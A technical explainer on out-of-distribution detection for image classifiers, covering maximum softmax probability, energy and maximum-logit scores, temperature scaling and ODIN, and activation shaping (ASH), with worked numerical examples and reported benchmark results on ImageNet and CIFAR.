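# Maximum softmax probability, activation shaping (ASH) and feature-space methods for out-of-distribution detection

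## The detection task, the classifier and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from outside the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. It mostly concerns classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, gives the example of a selfie shown to a food classifier, which will label it as some dish. An OOD detector gives every input a score, which should be high for pictures of the known dishes and low for the selfie. Inputs from the known classes are called in-distribution (ID).

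The term dates from 2017, and researchers have since published hundreds of papers on it. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence in its answer, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the score. Activation shaping (ASH), a method from 2022, removes most of the classifier's internal activations for an image before computing a score. Feature-space detectors compare an image's activations with those of the training images. Which method works best depends a good deal on what counts as OOD and how one measures success, so both need defining first.

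### One image through a classifier

A ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network of the kind that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Suppose one has been trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, including ostrich. A photograph of an ostrich enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Successive layers of small filters turn the pixels into a stack of coarse maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. An averaging step then reduces each map to a single number, which gives 2,048 numbers in total. These are the penultimate features, written h, and the part of the network that produces them is the backbone. Any internal value, in this layer or an earlier one, is an activation.

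The last layer is plain linear algebra: z = Wh + b. The matrix W has one row of 2,048 weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. The ostrich row, multiplied entry by entry with h and summed, plus the ostrich constant, gives the ostrich logit, which is the classifier's raw score for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)), where C is the number of classes.

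With only three classes, say ostrich, crane and flamingo, and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the known classes, whatever the photograph shows, because W has no row for "none of these".

Each step also loses information. Subtracting 4 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image with a high ostrich logit can get the same probabilities as one whose logits are all low, with ostrich the least low. In a ResNet-50, the step from features to logits maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000, which leaves at least 1,048 independent directions in which h can change without altering any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a score computed from the logits or probabilities misses changes in those directions, while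 a score computed from the features alone does not use the information about the classes in W.

A detector can therefore draw on the network at different points. It can use the output, either the probabilities, as MSP does, or the logits. The energy score, for instance, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. In the ostrich example it is about 5.07, and it drops to about 1.07 after the subtraction that left the probabilities unchanged. A detector can also alter the activations earlier in the network, as ASH does, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compute a score from the new logits. In the main ImageNet experiments of *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), the altered activations are the 2,048 numbers in h. Or a detector can skip the last layer and compare h itself with the features of the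 training images.

All of these are post-hoc detectors, meaning that they work on an already trained classifier. Djurisic and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to train the classifier on ID data, freeze its parameters, feed it OOD data, derive a score from its output, and measure how well the score separates ID from OOD inputs. Post-hoc methods are practical because retraining a large network just to add a detector can be prohibitively expensive. A feature-space detector still needs information from the training data, though, because it compares each input with the training features or a statistical summary of them.

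### What counts as out of distribution

CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A photograph of an apple belongs to none of them, so it is an example of semantic shift, in which the test data and the training data have no labels in common. A blurry photograph of a dog looks different from the training images but still belongs to one of the classes. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(x), differs from training, but the right label for a given image, P(y|x), stays the same.

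*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes. This is useful because real images often differ from the training data in both ways. A cropped photograph of a house number belongs to no CIFAR-10 class and looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 photograph, so a detector that flags it may have responded to either difference.

The house number is far-OOD, meaning it hardly resembles the training classes. A pickup truck is near-OOD. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "truck" covers only big trucks, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, and neither includes pickups. A pickup therefore counts as a new class, even though most people would find "truck" an understandable answer. Whoever builds the benchmark decides what counts as ID or OOD, and near the boundary that decision can look arbitrary.

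Most research on OOD detection targets semantic shift because, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, people normally want a classifier to cope with covariate shift. For example, it should still classify a blurry photo of a dog as a dog. They allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious user may prefer the model to refuse any scan that differs from its training scans, whatever the label.

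### The standard datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes of 600 images each, including pickup trucks, so each dataset is a ready source of near-OOD images for classifiers trained on the other. ImageNet-1k is much larger, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Its photographs come from Flickr and image searches. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its 1,000 categories were chosen so that none is a subcategory of another. Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things.

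Researchers take OOD data from other datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests CIFAR classifiers on the other CIFAR set and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data, and on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures and Places365 scenes as far-OOD data. For ImageNet-1k, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The ASH experiments on ImageNet use an older selection of iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Parts of this selection contain pictures of known classes, a flaw that later datasets try to remove.

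The labels "near" and "far" mean somewhat different things for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sort the OOD sets by what the images show. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sort its OOD sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because of how the sets were labelled.

### New classes or wrong answers

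Papers often justify detecting new classes on the grounds that a classifier is bound to be wrong about them and that wrong answers are dangerous. This reasoning also applies to the many inputs from known classes that a classifier gets wrong. Failure detection therefore flags every input that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had already treated error detection and OOD detection as two separate problems.

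New-class detection and failure detection require opposite decisions on a sharp, ordinary photograph of a cat that the classifier takes for a dog. A new-class detector should accept the image because cat is a training class, while a failure detector should reject it because the classifier's answer is wrong.

| Image shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Classifier's answer | New-class detection | Failure detection |
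|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of a cat | cat | accept | accept |
| Sharp photograph of a cat | dog | accept | reject |
| Blurry photograph of a dog | dog | accept | accept |
| Blurry photograph of a dog | horse | accept | reject |
| Pickup truck | truck | reject | reject |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that the usual OOD protocol rewards a detector for accepting misclassified ID images, although preventing such errors is the stated purpose of most papers that use it. For tests on new classes, they propose leaving misclassified ID images out of the evaluation so that these images don't affect the detector's score. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, argue that new-class detection is a goal in its own right, because a system that keeps learning needs to detect new classes, and flagging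 misclassified images of known classes doesn't help with that.

The ResNet-50 in the ASH experiments correctly classifies 76.13% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The two goals conflict on the rest, nearly 12,000 images.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector accepts an image as ID if its score is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise flags it as OOD. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well this works. If 99 images in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts every image is 99% accurate but catches no OOD images. Researchers therefore rely on two other measures.

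AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold τ varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. Chance gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a transformation that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms, does not change AUROC.

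FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold τ is set so that it accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. The name is short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where "positive" means ID.

Here are two invented detectors, each tested on five ID and five OOD images.

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
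| A | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 | 84% | 80% |
| B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 72% | 40% |

The AUROC of detector A is the share of the 25 pairs of ID and OOD scores in which the ID score is higher. The top four ID scores each exceed all five OOD scores, which gives 20 pairs, and the ID score of 0.30 exceeds only the OOD score of 0.20, which gives one more. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of five ID images means accepting all five, so τ has to drop to 0.30. Four of the five OOD scores lie above that, so FPR95 is 80%. Detector B has a lower AUROC of 18/25, or 72%, but its lowest ID score is 0.50 and only two OOD scores lie above that, so its FPR95 is 40%.

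So A ranks better overall but B does better at the threshold, because A gave one ID image a low score. The two measures can disagree far more than this. If a detector scores 90% of ID images above every OOD image and the other 10% below every OOD image, its AUROC is 90% but its FPR95 is 100%, because accepting 95% of the ID images requires a threshold below every OOD score. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, which are the odd and difficult members of known classes.

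A 95% threshold also limits how many misclassified ID images a detector can reject, however low its FPR95 on new classes. It can reject only 5% of ID images, and the ResNet-50 above misclassifies almost 24% of them. Even if every rejected ID image were misclassified, the detector would still accept roughly four fifths of the errors.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers differ in which class they treat as positive. This choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. On the toy scores, detector A must then reject everything up to 0.60, including one ID image in five (20%). Detector B must reject everything up to 0.85, including four ID images in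 five (80%). Detector A therefore has the better FPR95 when OOD is positive, while detector B has the better FPR95 on the same scores when ID is positive.

The two versions also differ in practice. When ID is positive, the threshold depends only on ID data, so it can stay the same when the OOD images change. The threshold varies with the OOD dataset when OOD is positive, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a detector in real use needs a threshold chosen before anyone knows what OOD inputs it will receive.

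## Maximum softmax probability

The maximum softmax probability of an input is the largest entry in the classifier's list of probabilities:

MSP(x) = max_i p_i = exp(z_max) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)), where z_max is the largest logit.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) for the ostrich photograph is 93.6%. People used MSP to reject inputs before there was a literature on OOD detection. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) tried rejecting images with a low softmax probability and found that this helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which are meaningless pictures designed to get a confident answer. MSP became the standard baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on images, text and speech in 2016.

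### A poor measure of confidence that still ranks inputs

Softmax probabilities don't measure confidence well. A classifier shown pure noise should spread its probability roughly evenly over the classes, but when Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on the MNIST digits and fed it images of random pixel values, its average MSP was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. With ten classes, nine logits of 0 and one of 5 give an MSP of 94%.

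However, detection depends only on the order of the scores. The MNIST network's MSP was usually even higher on real digits than on noise, so its AUROC for separating the two was 90%. Their core argument is that a probability can be far too high as a measure of confidence and still be lower, on average, for the inputs that a detector should flag.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on two tasks, error detection and out-of-distribution detection. For error detection, they divided each test set into examples the classifier got right and examples it got wrong, and measured how well MSP separated the two groups.

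| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | AUROC for detecting errors | Mean MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

To test OOD detection, they gave each classifier inputs from another source. MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, with an AUROC of 95%, and CIFAR-100 images from SUN with an AUROC of 91%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the ID side of these tests included misclassified images, but the proportions in its tables suggest that it did not. Leaving them out would tend to raise the AUROC, especially on CIFAR-100, where the classifier gets a fifth of the test images wrong.

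Some results were much weaker. When they trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup topics and held out the other five as OOD, the AUROC was 75%. It was 61% for a network that labels each word's part of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, which they describe as atypically close to the training data. The same part-of-speech labels apply to both kinds of text, so this is a test of covariate shift, and the network's average MSP of 93% on the weblogs may have been partly justified.

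Their speech experiments show that MSP detects a change in the input only if the change disturbs the classification. Background noise more than doubled the errors of one speech recogniser, and MSP detected the noisy recordings with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. The same noise raised a second network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and on that network MSP's AUROC fell to 70% for car noise and 68% for restaurant noise. The noisy recordings were still easy to tell from clean ones, since an extra component that they trained to separate clean recordings from artificially distorted ones reached 98% and 95% on the same noises.

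Language models can also have high MSPs that still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to 14 chat models and found that the models' MSPs did not match their rates of success. In the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers still had lower MSPs than right ones. The MSPs of more accurate models predicted correctness better but were no better calibrated.

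### Maximum logit and energy

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows what information it leaves out. The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom, and the logarithm of exp(z_max) is just z_max. So

log MSP = z_max − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

Reversing the sign gives

−log MSP = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)) − z_max.

The first term on the right is the energy score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derived this identity (their energy has the opposite sign) and proposed using the energy score by itself. The maximum logit, z_max, can also be used as a detector. MSP depends only on the difference between the energy score and z_max, so it stayed the same in the ostrich example when every logit fell by 4.

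An image with logits of 6, 2 and 1 has the same MSP as one with logits of 3, −1 and −2, because subtracting 3 from every logit doesn't change the differences between them. In both cases the largest logit exceeds the others by 4 and 5, so the MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−4) + exp(−5)), or about 0.976. The energy scores are about 6.02 and 3.02, and the maximum logits are 6 and 3. The gap between energy and maximum logit is larger when an image's two largest logits are almost equal.

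| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | 6 | 6.02 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 97.6% | 3 | 3.02 |
| 6, 5.9, 1 | 52.3% | 6 | 6.65 |

The third image has the lowest MSP but the highest energy score. This follows from the identity, in which the energy score equals the maximum logit minus the log of MSP. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that the term for the competing logits has a plus sign in the energy score and a minus sign in MSP. A second class with a high logit therefore raises the energy score and lowers MSP.

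Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is worth keeping because the maximum logit and the logsumexp of all the logits both tend to be higher for ID images, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a house number an MSP of 0.99 and a real CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0, while the energy scores were 7.11 and 11.19. Across six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The benefit was mostly at the FPR95 threshold, since the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% and fell on two of the six datasets, including Textures (88.5% to 85.2%).

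Their theoretical explanation is that training pushes up the energy score of the training images, but the training loss does not guarantee this because it depends only on the probabilities, not on the overall level of the logits. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers a more convincing explanation. A filter in the network gives its largest output when the image contains the pattern it has learned. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of these patterns, so their features tend to be smaller, which brings the logits closer to zero.

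This also helps to explain why MSP works as well as it does. If the features shrink by half and the constants in b are negligible, logits of 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and MSP drops from 97.6% to 82.1% because the gaps between the logits shrink too. The only part of a change that doesn't affect MSP is a shift of all the logits by the same amount.

Whether to discard that part depends on the detector's purpose. The third image in the table probably belongs to one of the two leading classes, so a new-class detector should accept it, as energy does. But the classifier could easily choose the wrong one, so a failure detector should give the image a low score, and MSP is better for this. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured both abilities on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. MSP had an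 AUROC of 90.4% for telling wrong answers from right ones, and energy had 82.1%. For telling OOD images from correctly classified ones, MSP averaged 91.0% and energy 92.1%. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) also found energy much worse than MSP at picking out likely errors.

None of MSP, energy and maximum logit is always the best score, even for OOD detection alone. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, MSP did best on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3 and maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

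### Temperature scaling

Another way to change MSP is to divide every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_C/T)).

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. It never changes which class is most probable, but it can change which of two images has the higher MSP. At T = 1, the exponential makes classes with logits far below the largest almost irrelevant, so MSP depends mainly on the classes with logits closest to the largest. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) showed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that at high temperatures the ranking of images by MSP depends on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others.

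They use a dog photograph to explain why this could help. Its dog logit is close to its cat logit, because dogs and cats look alike, but far above its truck logit. An OOD image may have one fairly large logit and several similar ones below it. For instance, the dog photograph might have logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat and −2 for truck, and the OOD image 5, 2 and 2. At T = 1 their MSPs are 88% and 91%, so the OOD image wrongly scores higher. At T = 10 they are 46% and 40%, because the large gap between dog and truck now has more effect on the MSP.

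Temperature scaling cannot recover the overall level of the logits, though. The images with logits (6, 2, 1) and (3, −1, −2) have the same gaps between logits, so they get the same MSP at every temperature.

Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, combines a high temperature, often 1,000, with a small change to the input. It changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the image's softmax score, then runs the altered image through the network. The score tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a detector in real use would not have, although they report that the choice of tuning dataset mattered little. Liu and colleagues found that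 high temperatures made the energy score worse at separating ID from OOD images.

### High confidence far from the training data

In theory, MSP should fail badly on some inputs. Most ResNet-type image classifiers are ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.

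Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number α eventually moves the image into a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at its own constant rate as α grows. If there are only two classes, with logits 2α and 1.9α, the gap between them is 0.1α, so MSP is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that MSP approaches 100% in this way for almost any starting image, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear coefficients within a region.

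Maximum logit and energy don't help in this example, because they also grow without limit. A fixed temperature only delays the effect. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, and that the fix has to come from training or from a different kind of model.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so real images cannot go that far, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual diagrams of this problem, which show two-dimensional data and confidence growing towards the edges, are misleading about deep networks. They trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all of them contained digit-like strokes.

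They also estimated how much each cause of failure contributes on ordinary benchmarks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five small image datasets and, for each, used the other four as OOD data. MSP had an average AUROC of 87.7%. Softmax entropy, a similar score that uses all the probabilities, had 88.4%. They then fitted a statistical model to the features of the training images and scored each input by how typical its features were. This score, which is not affected by excessive confidence far from the training data, had an average AUROC of 92.6%.

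They attribute the gain of 4.2 points over entropy to the combined effect of high confidence in empty parts of feature space and training images that are truly ambiguous between classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to OOD images whose features overlap with those of training images. The 7.4 figure is probably somewhat too high, because any weakness in the statistical model counts as overlap. Still, overlap had by far the larger estimated effect on the harder datasets, at 10.7 points for CIFAR-10 and 17.5 for CIFAR-100.

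### Probability shared between similar known classes

MSP can also wrongly flag in-distribution images when several classes look alike. ImageNet-1k has separate classes for the Siberian husky, the Eskimo dog and the malamute. Suppose a clear photograph of a husky gets a logit of 12 for each of the three and far lower logits for everything else, so its MSP is about 33%. An OOD image whose largest logit is 5, with the other 999 logits at −5, has an MSP of 96%. The detector would flag the husky and accept the OOD image. Maximum logit ranks the two correctly, because the husky scores 12 and the OOD image scores 5.

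Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed maximum logit for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They expected the problem to grow with the number of similar classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, average AUROC was nearly the same for MSP (90.08%) and maximum logit (90.22%). With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, maximum logit raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures and from 79% to 83% on Places365 scenes.

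The largest average gain came from a classifier of 365 scene types, where AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 scene types the classifier had not learned, the more relevant test of new classes, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 did not improve.

These gains could come either from avoiding the split between similar classes or from keeping the level of the logits. Hendrycks and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps separate the two explanations. For each predicted class, they computed the average list of probabilities on held-out ID images, so the list for "husky" would include a typical share for "malamute". They then scored each new image by how far its probabilities were from the closest of these lists. This method accounts for the usual split between similar classes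 but has no access to the level of the logits, because it uses only probabilities. It did about as well as maximum logit, with an average AUROC of 88.7% against 87.2% on ImageNet and a tie at 85.8% on scenes, which supports the first explanation.

### New classes with familiar features

A pickup truck has wheels, headlights, a windscreen and a cab. A CIFAR-10 classifier has learned to recognise features like these because they separate trucks and automobiles from animals, ships and aeroplanes. The pickup can therefore get a high truck logit and low logits for nearly every other class, which gives it a high MSP. Its open cargo bed may be new to the classifier, but training did not require the classifier to learn a feature for it.

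Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that such detectors generally respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the resulting error, in which a classifier confidently mistakes new classes for similar known ones. Maximum logit, energy and temperature scaling all start from the same logits, so they have the same problem.

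Liang and colleagues found that ODIN helped much less when the OOD images came from the same dataset as the training images. They randomly split the classes of CIFAR-100 into 80 for training and 20 to serve as OOD data. With a DenseNet, ODIN raised AUROC from 83.4% to 96.2% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, but only from 76.6% to 77.8% on the 20 held-out classes. Two other networks showed similarly small gains on the held-out classes. This suggests that a large improvement on OOD images from a different dataset may not carry over to new classes photographed in the same style.

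Whether another post-hoc detector could do better depends on where the network loses the information. If a pickup and a large truck produce the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. Pearce and colleagues tried to measure this overlap. But the features may differ in ways that the last layer suppresses. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small weights in that layer weaken features that don't help to separate the known classes, even if those features would help to reveal a new one. Its detector combines the features before and after this weakening, and both contributed to its performance, which is a reason to look at the features directly.

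*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the difficulty is one of principle, because standard detectors measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution. MSP measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others, so it can be high for an out-of-distribution pickup that looks much more like a truck than a frog.

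### Why MSP remains the baseline

MSP adds almost no computation, because the classifier already computes its probabilities and MSP only has to find the largest one. It has no settings to tune and needs no access to the training data, which may be private or too large to store. Like the other detectors, it needs some ID images to choose a threshold. ODIN, by contrast, has two settings to choose and must calculate how every pixel affects the score before running the network a second time.

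Researchers still use MSP as a baseline partly by convention. The small amount of computation it needs can't be the whole reason, because maximum logit and energy need just as little. Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compute MSP on their own classifiers and compare new detectors with that, rather than with the exact numbers in their paper. This made MSP a baseline that anyone could apply to any new network or dataset. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on images of plant diseases, still compares every other method with MSP on an ordinary ResNet-18.

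MSP has also been hard to beat by a wide and consistent margin. Pearce and colleagues note that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improved AUROC by only 1 to 5 points. Xia and Bouganis found that ViM, which adds feature information to the energy score, reduced FPR95 by more than 50 points on random noise but raised it by more than 20 points on new classes similar to the known ones.

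## How activation shaping works and what its authors reported

MSP and the energy score use the classifier's logits unchanged. Activation shaping changes how the logits are computed, as do two earlier methods that ASH builds on. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that OOD images often give a few penultimate features of a ResNet-50 unusually high values, which can raise the logits. Their method caps every feature at the 90th percentile of the features on ID data, which was 1.0 for the ResNet-50. In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) instead remove weights from the last layer. They multiply each weight by the feature it acts on, average the product over the training images, and keep only the weights with the highest averages, discarding 70% of the weights on ImageNet. Both methods then compute the energy score from the new logits.

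ReAct needs in-distribution data to set its activation ceiling, and DICE needs it to compute its averages. ASH computes its threshold from the image it is scoring, so it needs no statistics from other images.

### Pruning, binarising and scaling

The code that Djurisic and colleagues published puts ASH between the averaging step and the last layer. In a ResNet-50 it therefore receives the 2,048 penultimate features, none of which is negative. The method has one setting, the pruning percentage p, and works as follows:

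1. Find the threshold t, which is the p-th percentile of this image's own features. If p is 90, about 90% of the features lie below t.
2. Set every feature below t to zero.
3. Treat the remaining features in one of three ways. ASH-P (for pruning) leaves them alone. ASH-B (for binarising) sets them all to s/n, where s is the sum of the features before pruning and n is the number that remain. ASH-S (for scaling) multiplies them all by exp(s1/s2), where s1 is the sum of the features before pruning and s2 is the sum after it.
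4. Send the result through the last layer and compute the energy score from the new logits.

Here are two invented images with only ten features each, at p = 80, so that each image keeps its two largest features.

| | Flat image | Peaked image |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum before pruning | 20 | 8 |
| Sum after pruning | 6 | 6 |
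| Kept features under ASH-P | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Kept features under ASH-B | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |
| Scale factor in ASH-S | exp(20/6), about 28 | exp(8/6), about 3.8 |
| Kept features under ASH-S | 84.1, 84.1 | 19.0, 3.8 |

The two kept features add up to 6 in both images, but the flat image's scale factor is more than seven times the peaked image's. This is because pruning removed 14 of the flat image's total of 20, but only 2 of the peaked image's total of 8.

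To see the effect on the energy score, suppose the classifier has three classes. The first class has a weight of 0.5 on each of the first two features and zero on the rest, and the other two classes always have logits of 0. Before shaping, both images have a logit of 3 for the first class and an energy score of 3.10. ASH-P changes neither score, because the features it removes had no weight. ASH-B raises the scores to 10.0 for the flat image and 4.0 for the peaked one, and ASH-S raises them to 84.1 and 11.4. The scores now differ because ASH-B and ASH-S use information about the discarded features that the original logits did not contain. This helps detection only if ID images tend to lose a larger share of their total activation to pruning than OOD images do.

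At p = 90, the largest 10% of an image's features hold between 10% and 100% of the total, so the ratio s1/s2 lies between 1 and 10, and the scale factor, exp(s1/s2), lies between about 2.7 and 22,000. The factor depends only on how the total is spread over the features. If every feature doubles, both sums double and the factor stays the same, although the logits still grow because the features are larger.

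Djurisic and colleagues chose the exponential function because it worked best in their tests. Multiplying by s1/s2 directly, which restores the features to their original total, gave an average FPR95 of 36.7% on ImageNet, compared with 22.8% for the exponential version. According to *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, all of ASH's benefit comes from the scaling, and pruning is harmful.

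The settings of a software library's ASH implementation are worth checking before use. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.ash*, from the pytorch-ood library, describes ASH as removing the highest activations, although the code correctly keeps them. The library defaults to ASH-S with p at 65, while Djurisic and colleagues used 90 for ASH-S on ImageNet. Its usage example applies ASH before the averaging step instead of after it.

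### Results on ImageNet

In 2022 Djurisic and colleagues reported the following averages for a ResNet-50 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. They counted ID as positive.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.99% | 66.95% |
| Energy | 86.17% | 58.41% |
| DICE | 90.77% | 34.75% |
| ReAct | 92.95% | 31.43% |
| DICE with ReAct | 93.40% | 27.25% |
| ASH-P | 89.04% | 50.32% |
| ASH-B | 95.06% | 22.73% |
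| ASH-S | 95.12% | 22.80% |

ASH-S and ASH-B cut the number of accepted OOD images by more than half compared with the energy score alone. ASH-P, which only prunes, gave a much smaller gain and did worse than both ReAct and DICE.

ASH-B and ASH-S have almost the same averages but differ on individual datasets. ASH-S did best on iNaturalist and Textures, with FPR95s of 11.5% and 11.9%. It was worse than ReAct on the two scene datasets, scoring 28.0% on SUN and 39.8% on Places, compared with ReAct's 24.2% and 33.9%. ASH-B beat the earlier methods on all four datasets, though only by 0.4 points on Places.

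Djurisic and colleagues ran the same tests on MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for mobile devices. DICE combined with ReAct did slightly better than ASH, with an AUROC of 92.7% and an FPR95 of 31.6%. ASH-B had 92.1% and 35.7%, and ASH-S had 91.0% and 38.7%. The comparison somewhat favored DICE with ReAct, because they tried nine combinations of settings for it and reported the best one, while for ASH they kept the values of p from ResNet-50.

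### Results on CIFAR

The ASH experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used a DenseNet-101, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. The six OOD datasets were SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of the scene collection LSUN, one cropped and one resized.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
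| MSP | 92.46% | 48.73% | 74.36% | 80.13% |
| Energy | 94.57% | 26.55% | 81.19% | 68.45% |
| DICE | 95.24% | 20.83% | 87.23% | 49.72% |
| ASH-P | 95.22% | 23.45% | 82.71% | 64.53% |
| ASH-B | 96.02% | 20.23% | 88.04% | 48.73% |
| ASH-S | 96.61% | 15.05% | 90.02% | 41.40% |

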